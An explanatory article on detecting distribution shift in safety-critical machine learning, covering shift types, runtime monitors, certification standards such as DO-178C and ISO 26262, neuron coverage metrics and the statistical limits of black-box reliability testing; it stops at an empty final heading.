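# Detecting distribution shift in safety-critical machine learning, and the limits of black-box testing

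## What distribution shift is and why safety engineers monitor for it

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of the data engineers used to train and test a machine-learning model and that of the data the model receives in use. A test result is evidence about new data only to the extent that the new data resembles the test data, so a shift can make the result unreliable even if the model is unchanged. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues pointed out in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) that textbook methods assume the two distributions are identical, although they differ in almost every real application. For example, spammers change their style while a spam filter is still in development, and a camera maker sells its recognition software for use on other cameras, which produce slightly different pictures.

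A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives self-driving cars, surgical robots and drones over cities as examples. Many such systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. A typical one is a deep neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels, the correct answers that people have attached to example images. This method is attractive because it does not require a written description of what a pedestrian looks like, which nobody knows how to produce. The lack of such descriptions also makes learned components fit poorly with safety standards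 built on written requirements.

A trained neural network is a black box, a component that people judge only by its inputs and outputs. Each unit of the network takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant and, in one of the most popular designs, replaces a negative result with zero. Engineers can inspect every weight, but they cannot tell from the weights why the network made a car brake, so they have to judge it by its behavior. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, count this among the main obstacles to certifying such networks.

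A black box also gives little warning when conditions change. An ordinary program usually stops with an error message when it receives input of the wrong type. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observed in *Failing Loudly* that learned components tend to fail silently. A pedestrian detector given a foggy image still produces an answer in the usual format, and its confidence score can be high even when the answer is wrong.

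### Covariate, label and concept shift

A car has a forward camera and a model that labels every image "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Let x be an image and y the correct answer. Informally, a distribution is everything that can occur and how often each thing occurs in the long run. P(x) is the frequency of each kind of image, P(y) is the frequency of each answer, and P(y|x), read "P of y given x", is the probability of each answer for a particular image. Engineers only ever have samples from the distribution, and even two samples from the same distribution differ a little by chance.

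Let P be the distribution in training and testing, and Q the distribution in use. A shift occurs whenever P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y), meaning that some combination of image x and answer y has become more or less frequent. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) proposed this definition in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* after finding the same idea under at least six other names. The main types of shift differ in which part of the distribution changes.

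When fog appears, foggy images that were rare in training become common, but the correct answer for any given image stays the same because a person in fog is still a pedestrian. This is covariate shift ("covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable), in which P(x) ≠ Q(x) but P(y|x) = Q(y|x).

Such a shift can do harm even though the rule that links images to answers is intact, because the model may only approximate that rule. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, argued that the shift does no harm to a model that has the rule exactly right. But a straight line fitted to a curve can run close to it where the training points lay and far from it elsewhere. If the inputs move to where the two are far apart, the error grows, even though the line and the curve stay the same. Similarly, a detector trained in sunshine may approximate the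 rule well for sunlit images and poorly for others.

Suppose that the school holidays end and pedestrians become more common but look the same as before. Then P(y) ≠ Q(y), while P(x|y) = Q(x|y). Researchers call this label shift, or prior probability shift. It changes the best answer for an ambiguous image. Say that a dim upright shape appears in 20 percent of the images that contain a pedestrian and in 5 percent of those that do not. If one image in ten contains a pedestrian, the probability that such a shape is a pedestrian is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.045), or about 31 percent. If four in ten do, the probability is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.03), or about 73 percent. A model tuned to the old proportion would still answer "no pedestrian", even though a pedestrian is now more likely.

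Concept shift is a change in the correct label for a given input. For example, when stand-up electric scooters come into use, engineers might at first label their riders as pedestrians. Later they decide that the car must predict a rider's path as it would a cyclist's, and they move riders out of the pedestrian class. The same image now has a different correct label, so P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x), while P(x) = Q(x). Only this rule change is pure concept shift. The arrival of the scooters was a covariate shift, because the car's camera began to capture new kinds of images. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which P(x) and P(y|x) change together, because they considered them rare and currently impossible to solve. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) found no reason to think such cases are rare, and the scooter example suggests that they could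 easily arise.

The table below gives the full pattern. It follows *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), with two varieties of covariate shift merged.

| | Frequency of each input | Frequency of each answer | Inputs that go with a given answer | Answer to a given input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | changes | may change | change | same |
| Label shift | changes | changes | same | changes |
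| Pure concept shift | same | changes | change | changes |

For monitoring, the first column matters most. The car receives images without correct labels, so a monitor with no other information can observe only how often different inputs occur. Covariate shift and label shift both change those frequencies, but pure concept shift does not, so even the most sensitive comparison of inputs cannot detect it.

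Such a comparison also cannot show which kind of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift, so an engineer also has to use knowledge of causes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "covariate shift" only for problems in which the input determines the answer, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They use "label shift" only for problems in which the answer produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. The road camera arguably fits both descriptions, because a person in the road causes the pixels, but an annotator derives the label from the pixels.

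### Shift, unusual input and error

A distribution shift, a strange input and a mistake by the model are separate events, though people often speak of them as one. The same car can encounter any of them without the other two.

Distribution shift, unusual inputs and model errors can each occur without the other two. Suppose a car with a vision model drives through a crowded square on market day. The mixture of images differs from the training data, so the distribution has shifted, but each image resembles many in the training data and the model classifies them all correctly. On another day, in ordinary traffic, a man in a dinosaur costume crosses the road and the model correctly outputs "pedestrian". The input is very unusual, but one such image does not show that the distribution has shifted, because an unchanged distribution also occasionally produces rare images. Finally, on a clear morning,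 the model misses a woman in a grey coat beside a lamp post, although both the image and the traffic are ordinary.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those in the training data, though the model may still handle it correctly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term out-of-model-scope (OMS) for any input on which a particular model is wrong, including inputs that resemble the training data. The paper defines the scope of a model f as the set of inputs x for which f(x) equals the true answer. The set of OMS inputs therefore changes when engineers replace one network with another, while the set of OOD inputs depends only on the task and the training data.

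The same paper illustrates that out-of-distribution inputs and the inputs a model gets wrong only partly overlap. Guérin and colleagues took a network that classifies small photographs of animals and vehicles and increased the brightness of the test images. Accuracy was 93.7 percent on the original images, 80.4 percent at brightness factor 2, 55.2 percent at factor 3 and 37.9 percent at factor 4. There is no obvious brightness at which the images become out-of-distribution. A monitor that rejected everything at factor 2 would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one, while a monitor that accepted all the originals would let through the 6.3 percent that the network gets wrong without any change in brightness. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that even the training set often contains examples that the finished model misclassifies.

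This independence has one exception. If the correct answer is not among the model's possible outputs, as when a cat-and-dog classifier receives a photo of a frog, the input is unusual and the model is certain to be wrong.

Accuracy fell at every step away from the familiar images, so unfamiliarity is a real but rough sign of danger, and the two are easy to confuse. A shift in a whole population is also a rough sign. Rabanser and colleagues note that a shift can in theory damage performance to any degree, but that in practice distributions change constantly and the change is often benign.

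### The proposal in its simplest form

Engineers watch for shift mainly because they usually cannot measure a model's errors as it runs, since nobody is on hand to supply the correct answer for each image. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls labelled data from deployed models scarce and costly, and proposes combining some labelled inputs with unlabelled ones at each round of monitoring. Researchers more often propose methods that need no labels after deployment.

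To monitor for distribution shift, engineers store a record of normal inputs, called the reference data, before deployment. During operation, a separate component called the runtime monitor measures how far live inputs differ from that record. If the difference exceeds a set limit, the system stops relying on the model and switches to a fallback, such as braking or handing control to a person. "Normal" may mean the training data or the operational design domain, which is the stated conditions of weather, place and speed under which the system is meant to work. Comparing inputs doesn't require access to the model's internals, so the method works on a black box. However, it measures how closely inputs resemble the reference data, not whether the model's outputs are correct. It will therefore raise alarms over harmless shifts and raise none when the model misses a pedestrian in a scene that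 resembles the reference data.

A case now before the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, shows why engineers want such a component and how much can depend on it. Tesla's driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving, navigates by cameras alone. Since Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, the system has included a detector meant to recognise when the camera view has degraded and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update to the detector might have affected three of the nine.

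The regulator upgraded its inquiry in March 2026, and it now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) described glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common conditions, and asked Tesla how the detector identifies an obscured view and how long it takes. These documents suggest that a monitor that warns too late helps a driver little more than having no monitor, but they do not establish a distribution shift, since Tesla's training data may well have included fog and glare.

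### Where the idea came from

The concept of distribution shift came from statistics and machine learning. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term covariate shift in 2000, and a 2009 volume on dataset shift was the first to collect work on the subject. Much of that work aimed to repair the model, for instance by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. Safety engineers had been asking a different question, whether a machine should keep acting on the model's output.

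Dependability engineers assume that faults will occur, so they add mechanisms that detect an error and recover from it before it becomes a catastrophe. Ferreira and colleagues list some older names for such a mechanism, including safety kernel, safety manager and safety bag. The classic versions are deliberately simple. For example, to keep a factory robot from hitting a person, engineers write a rule that compares the robot's braking distance with its laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle, and the monitor steps in when the margin runs out.

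A hand-written rule based on a simple laser signal is not enough for pedestrian detection. An emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but only slow a little for a moving vehicle, and the signal is not enough to distinguish them. A car that stopped for every obstacle would be of little use, and nobody can write the required rule using raw pixels. Researchers therefore began to replace the hand-written rule with a statistical one, fitted to training data.

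The two lines of work came together around 2020. The survey by Huang and colleagues put distributional shift, out-of-distribution detection and run-time monitoring under a single heading in its list of future challenges. *SafeML*, published in 2020, proposed statistically comparing training data with live data as a safety measure, and reported no earlier publication on classifier safety that used such comparisons. Rabanser and colleagues had already tested similar comparisons as a general alarm for shift, but *SafeML* was new in using the statistical distance between the two datasets to estimate whether a classifier was still accurate enough to rely on.

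Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) found in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that research on operating conditions, unusual inputs and model errors had largely developed in isolation, and that no single type of monitor covered the whole range of threats. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (November 2026), which uses a search-and-rescue drone as its example, still described monitoring after deployment as a potential solution.

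## What safety standards require and where learned models do not fit

Established safety standards do not rely on exhaustive testing, because nobody can carry it out, even on ordinary software. A function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to test them all. The standards instead combine limited testing with written requirements, traceability between requirements and code, review, and a measure of how much of the code the tests execute. The difficulty of certifying learned components is often blamed on a demand for exhaustive testing, but *SafeML*, the 2020 proposal to compare live data with training data, made the narrower complaint that testing alone does not satisfy high safety standards if the system is a black box.

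Most of the other evidence depends on people being able to read the program, which they cannot do with the weights of a learned component.

### The evidence that established standards combine

RTCA, an American standards body, published the aircraft software standard DO-178C in 2011. Under it, engineers write down what the software must do and refine these requirements until a programmer can turn them into code. They record which requirement each piece of code serves and derive tests from the requirements. A tool then measures structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests executed.

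The required test coverage depends on how serious a failure could be. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement, and at Level B they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At Level A, which is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, the tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the code contains "if the wheels are on the ground and the speed is above 80 knots", the tests must show that the wheel condition and the speed condition can each change the result. Code that the tests never execute indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code with no purpose.

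This process does not produce a probability of failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) points out that DO-178C warns that reaching a software level does not give the software a failure rate. By contrast, IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial electronic safety systems, recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at the highest of its four safety integrity levels, although according to its own annex that level needs billions of hours of failure-free operation.

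Daniels and Tudor think this use of statistics is a mistake. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without an error and fail the next day. Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood, who defend the statistical approach, accept that a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever they recur. They reply that nobody knows when those circumstances will arise, so engineers can treat the failures as random.

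Learned components make this dispute harder to avoid. Engineers normally treat a known failure in ordinary software as a defect to remove. But a trained model usually gets some of its test data wrong, and its developers cannot fix those errors one by one as they would fix lines of code. A standard that does not assign failure rates has no obvious place for a component that its developers expect to fail sometimes.

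ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Engineers identify hazardous events, rate each one from ASIL A, the lowest risk, to ASIL D, and set a safety goal for it. The software requirements inherit the rating. The standard lists software development techniques, such as inspecting the code and measuring structural coverage, and grades how strongly it recommends each one at each rating. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification methods for machine learning in cars, states that some of the standard's process requirements clearly cannot apply to learned units.

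### Requirements, traceability and review

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines where the standard and machine learning conflict. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers fully specify what a component does and check each refinement against the level above it. A training set cannot replace such a specification, because it contains only some of the possible inputs and does not define how the component should treat the rest. Engineers also cannot simply write the missing specification for a category such as "pedestrian", because people seem to recognise it partly by rules and partly by resemblance to examples.

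Engineers can still require a learned component to identify pedestrians, and they can trace that requirement to the hazard of hitting one. At a lower level, they can specify the data, such as a certain number of images taken at night or in rain, or of people in wheelchairs, and check that the collected images match. They can also write partial requirements. Salay and colleagues suggest that if a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, a filter can remove detections of anything taller. This rule catches absurd outputs, but it would not catch a postbox misidentified as a pedestrian, because a postbox is also less than nine feet tall.

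A requirement on data is weaker than a requirement on behaviour. Training the same design twice on the same data can produce two different networks, and both would meet the data requirement even if only one recognised a cyclist at dusk. The data may also under-represent the cases that matter most for safety, because these are often rare.

Traceability has a similar limit. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that aviation developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and demonstrate by testing that it meets each one. With a hand-written braking program, an assessor can point to the line that compares the distance to an obstacle with the stopping distance, and to the requirement behind that line. With a neural network, the assessor can trace the hazard to the requirement, and from there to the data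 and the training procedure, but no further, because engineers have no accepted way to show which weights satisfy which requirement. Even if they identified a group of units that responded to pedestrians, retraining on slightly different data could rearrange the network's internal structure, and they would have to repeat the analysis.

The problem grows as more of the system is learned. Some developers have trained a single network to turn raw sensor data into steering commands, without separate components for finding the lane or planning a path. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage this approach, because assessors rely on a stable division of the system into parts that they can examine one at a time.

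Reviewers can still read the training code, the data specification and the labels, but not the weights. To find out how much of the standard this affects, Salay and colleagues reviewed its 75 software techniques, 34 of which apply to individual units. About 40 percent of those 34, such as the rule against using the same variable name for two purposes, have no meaning for a learned component. Others, such as code walk-throughs, would need adapting. Most of those that apply unchanged treat the component as a black box, as boundary-value testing does. A few do not, such as fault injection, in which engineers break connections or change weights and observe the effect.

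This count depends on judgement and refers to the 2011 edition of the standard, but it shows that without the techniques that depend on readable code, the evidence for a learned component comes mostly from testing. *SafeML* criticised this situation. Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard state the purpose of each technique, so that engineers could find another way to achieve it. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), assessed every software requirement in ISO 26262 and proposed new ones where machine learning left gaps.

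### Code coverage of a small network

Structural coverage can reach 100 percent on a neural network without revealing anything about its decisions. Suppose that a small network decides whether a car should brake. Its inputs are the car's speed v, in metres per second, and the distance d, in metres, to a stationary obstacle. The car should brake if the obstacle is less than two seconds away, which means that 2v − d is greater than zero. After training, the network computes:

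- unit 1 = max(0, 2v − d)
- unit 2 = max(0, v − 20)
- total = unit 1 − 5 × unit 2

The car brakes if the total is greater than zero. Unit 1 implements the correct rule. Unit 2 is an accident of training that went uncorrected because the data contained almost no driving above 20 metres per second (72 km/h).

The program that runs this network is only a few lines long. For each unit, it calculates a weighted sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative. It then combines the results and outputs "brake" if the total is positive and "do not brake" otherwise.

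| | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 | brake | yes |
| Test 2 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | do not brake | yes |
| Test 3 | 21 | 20 | 22 | 1 | 17 | brake | yes |
| Not tested | 30 | 20 | 40 | 10 | −10 | do not brake | no |

Tests 1 and 2 together execute every line and take both branches of every decision. In test 1 the program keeps one sum and replaces the other with zero, and the two tests together produce both outputs. Each decision contains a single condition, so the tests also achieve MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure in DO-178C. Yet at 30 metres per second the car does not brake for an obstacle 20 metres ahead. The coverage tool cannot detect this failure because the program reads the weights as data, and the same few lines could run a network with millions of weights.

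*DeepXplore* (2017) confirmed this on 15 networks whose tasks included recognising digits, steering a car and detecting malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to execute every line of each network's code.

### Neuron coverage as a substitute

*DeepXplore* proposed measuring test coverage by neurons instead of lines of code. Its metric, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Huang and colleagues describe it as a variant of statement coverage for neural networks.

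In the braking example, with a threshold of zero, tests 1 and 2 give a neuron coverage of 50 percent because unit 2 stays at zero. This would prompt an engineer to try a higher speed, which is the right next step. But test 3 raises the coverage to 100 percent, and the network passes that test too. Unit 2 does little harm at 21 metres per second and a great deal at 30, but neuron coverage measures only whether the unit was active.

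The early results were encouraging. The ten inputs that had executed all the code activated at most 33.1 percent of the neurons in any network, and only 0.3 percent in one, so the new measure at least did not reach its maximum as quickly as code coverage. In a network for handwritten digits, a typical image activated about 84 of 268 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared 46. *DeepXplore* also searched for inputs that would activate new neurons and make several networks disagree, and found thousands of errors.

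Neuron coverage may not have helped to find those errors. In three comparisons on digit images, the search found fewer disagreements when it also optimized for coverage (776 against 871 in the first), although the images it produced differed more from the originals. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a six-neuron network whose coverage falls from 67 percent at a threshold of 0 to 17 percent at 0.75.

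Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested whether higher coverage makes a test set better. They modified two algorithms that make small changes to an image to fool a network, adding a term that rewards the activation of more neurons. With these they generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, with more than 200,000 images in total. Only 2 of the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of errors found, while 33 showed a negative correlation. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

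The errors in this experiment came from deliberate attacks, so the results are weaker evidence about errors caused by fog or an unusual pedestrian. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, though they do not call it useless. They add that even in ordinary software, code coverage may not correlate with the number of defects found. That is a smaller problem for DO-178C, where engineers use coverage to check tests they have already derived from requirements. When those tests leave a line of code unexecuted, engineers go back to the requirements, which they cannot do for an inactive neuron because no requirement corresponds to it.

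Later studies mostly agree. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported the result in its title. Retraining three small digit-recognition networks on inputs generated by *DeepXplore* had improved their accuracy by 1 to 3 percent more than other methods did. But *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, confirmed an earlier finding that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based ones, which calculate how to change an input so that the network gets it wrong. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, called the evidence linking coverage to model quality generally discouraging.

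Researchers have responded with more elaborate measures. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, reviewed six, including a version of MC/DC, and built a tool that calculates them all. A more recent measure, Neural Coverage, avoids thresholds by calculating how much neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, showed that Neural Coverage can fall when engineers add tests. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still in the set. The measure's inventors had suggested ignoring any test that lowers the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In experiments, changing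 the order lowered the result by up to 10.42 percent. The measure also has no maximum, so engineers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues accept that it may still be useful for guiding a program that generates tests.

### Newer standards for cars

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a source of harm that arises from malfunctioning behaviour. This definition fits learned components awkwardly, because a camera network can miss a pedestrian while every chip and line of code works as designed. ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", published in full in 2022, addresses this gap. It covers harm that occurs without a fault because the system does not perform well enough, as well as harm from foreseeable misuse. Engineers classify driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to reduce the hazardous ones, including those nobody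 has thought of yet. This work continues after the vehicle goes on sale, since the unknown scenarios may appear only on the road.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is specifically about AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and covers selecting and checking data before deployment, as well as safety measures during operation. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is for vehicles that operate without a human driver. The developer must present a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and must track indicators in operation that show whether the argument's assumptions still hold.

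These documents give monitoring a formal place, but they do not prescribe a statistical test or an alarm threshold. Some of the research has started to reach standards bodies. According to *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), the German specification DIN SPEC 92005, on measuring uncertainty in machine learning, cites *SafeML*, though the citation does not oblige anyone to use the method.

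### Newer rules for aircraft

In aviation, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began joint work on machine learning in 2019. Their process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is meant to be the equivalent of DO-178C for developers of learned components. The first version concentrates on models that engineers train before deployment and then freeze. Freezing the model lets an assessor examine the same weights that will be used in flight, but the conditions around the aircraft can still change.

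The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, is writing its own rules. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) acknowledged that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next. It therefore wants evidence of how developers selected and labelled the data, and of whether the data represent the conditions in which the system will operate. It also suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the output. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies all its output.

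EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA describes the rules as a response to the EU's AI Act that should maintain the current level of safety. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA still had to respond to the comments in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

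The agency's concept papers, which are guidance and not law, go further. In June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03 and invited comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says this issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which the human may be elsewhere or absent. If no pilot is present to notice a problem, safety depends more on automatic monitoring.

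EASA's guidance already includes two forms of runtime monitoring, which *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes as mandatory supervision of the environmental conditions and a check that the operating conditions match the training distribution. The first checks whether the flight is within the operational design domain, so it might flag low visibility near a runway. The second compares the flight with the training data and could flag a runway unlike any in the training images, even on a clear day.

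*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), published by the German Aerospace Center, found that EASA offers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system's operation into requirements for the learned part. Developers have to define the operating conditions for the aircraft system, then for its AI component and then for each network, and keep the three consistent. Otherwise, a runway light that matters to the whole system could be missing from the network's data specification, and the monitor would have the same gap.

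### Legal duties to monitor after sale

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data about the system's performance throughout its life. A learned component in a medical device can fall under this duty. Those in cars and aircraft mostly do not, because the Act leaves them to their own sector's legislation, which must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. This is why EASA is writing separate rules.

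Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses it lists directly, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A manufacturer should take the binding date from the consolidated text of the Act rather than from summaries written in 2024.

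The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued guidance in December 2024 on how a manufacturer can get advance approval for specified changes to a learned component, including retraining, so that it does not need a new application each time. In draft guidance in January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers describe how they would monitor a device's performance after sale. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and how to detect when that performance drifts, so it evidently did not consider the choice of method settled.

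The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reached a similar conclusion for AI in general. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It reports broad agreement that monitoring after deployment is necessary, but a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for the methods and tools, and it lists detecting drift among the open difficulties. Participants also pointed out that measurements often have to be specific to one use, which makes common tools hard to build.

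This is a record of practitioners' views, mainly on generative AI, and not a test of monitoring methods. A pedestrian detector has a narrower task, so its developers may find it easier to decide what to measure, but they face some of the same questions. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and how, and one said it was also unclear what the plan was once a monitor detected an anomaly.

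## How much black-box testing can prove

Testing can put an upper limit on how often a black box fails, but proving a lower failure rate takes a longer test. A test would have to run for hundreds of thousands of years to prove the failure rates that aviation authorities demand of critical aircraft systems. This is a bigger problem for a learned component than for ordinary software, because engineers cannot get the missing evidence by reading the code.

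### The failure-free test

Suppose engineers run a system under realistic conditions for t hours without a failure. If failures occur independently at a constant average rate of r per hour, the probability of such a run is e^(−rt). A system that fails once per 1,000 hours on average has a 37 percent chance of running 1,000 hours without failing, and a 5 percent chance of running 3,000.

To support the claim that the failure rate is below r, engineers choose t so that a system with rate r or worse would rarely pass. At 95 percent confidence, "rarely" means at most one time in twenty:

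- e^(−rt) = 0.05
- rt = ln 20 ≈ 3
- t ≈ 3/r

A 95 percent confidence level means that a system that misses the target has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, not that a system that passes has a 95 percent probability of meeting the target.

A common target for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The formula then gives 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 3/r to about 4.7/r. The calculation assumes that nobody modifies the system during the test, that conditions stay the same, and that someone notices every failure.

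*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same formula to miles driven by self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95 percent confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the report. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires about 96 deaths. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 400 years to cover that distance.

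A contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers asked in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, covering the same distance would take 14 years. This is a fair objection to the 400-year figure, but Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could demonstrate before release. A fleet of 100,000 cars would already be in public use, so the evidence would arrive after the public had taken the risk.

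### Why more copies and faster tests do not close the gap

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined how engineers might shorten reliability testing. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, or one failure per 10 billion hours on average, and calculated the expected wait for the first failure.

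| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

The target here is ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours. The times are also only average waits, and a failure-free test at 95 percent confidence would take three times as long. Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies. Copies of a neural network cost almost nothing, but they add evidence only if each receives different inputs. Ten thousand copies processing the same recorded drive will normally all produce the same result.

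Running tests faster than real time can greatly shorten testing for systems that act infrequently. If each test takes a tenth of a second, as Butler and Finelli assumed, a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would still need more than a million years of testing, while a system that acts once a day would need 1.3 years. They warned that each test usually takes longer for slower systems, and that someone must also check whether each answer is correct.

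The main obstacle to black-box testing of a perception network is probably getting realistic, correctly labelled images. A data centre can process images far faster than a car can collect them, but people still have to gather and label the images. If the labellers make one mistake per thousand images and the model makes one per million, the labelling mistakes will outnumber the model's errors by a thousand to one.

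Engineers might instead fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to about 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

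Frequent faults tend to appear first, so the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cited data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution. They also warned that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run can show that it has not. Retraining a network arguably increases this risk, because it can change every weight at once.

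Nor can engineers simply multiply the failure rates of two redundant components, unless they can show that the two fail independently.

### What a run without failures supports

Littlewood and Strigini showed that one failure per billion hours is a reasonable target for a critical aircraft system. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about nine hours a day, accumulates roughly 100 million flight hours in 30 years. At the target rate, the chance that a given system fails catastrophically at least once in that time is about 0.1, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

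They then considered what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. They took a Bayesian approach, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and evidence changes it. They gave every possible failure rate equal weight at the start, updated the weights after the clean run and averaged the chance of survival over them. The probability of a further t hours without failure comes out as

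t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 without failure is one half, of another 9,000 one tenth, and of another million about one in a thousand. An engineer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion such hours. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that the starting assumption is open to dispute, but argued that no reasonable alternative would close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

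### The mix of test conditions

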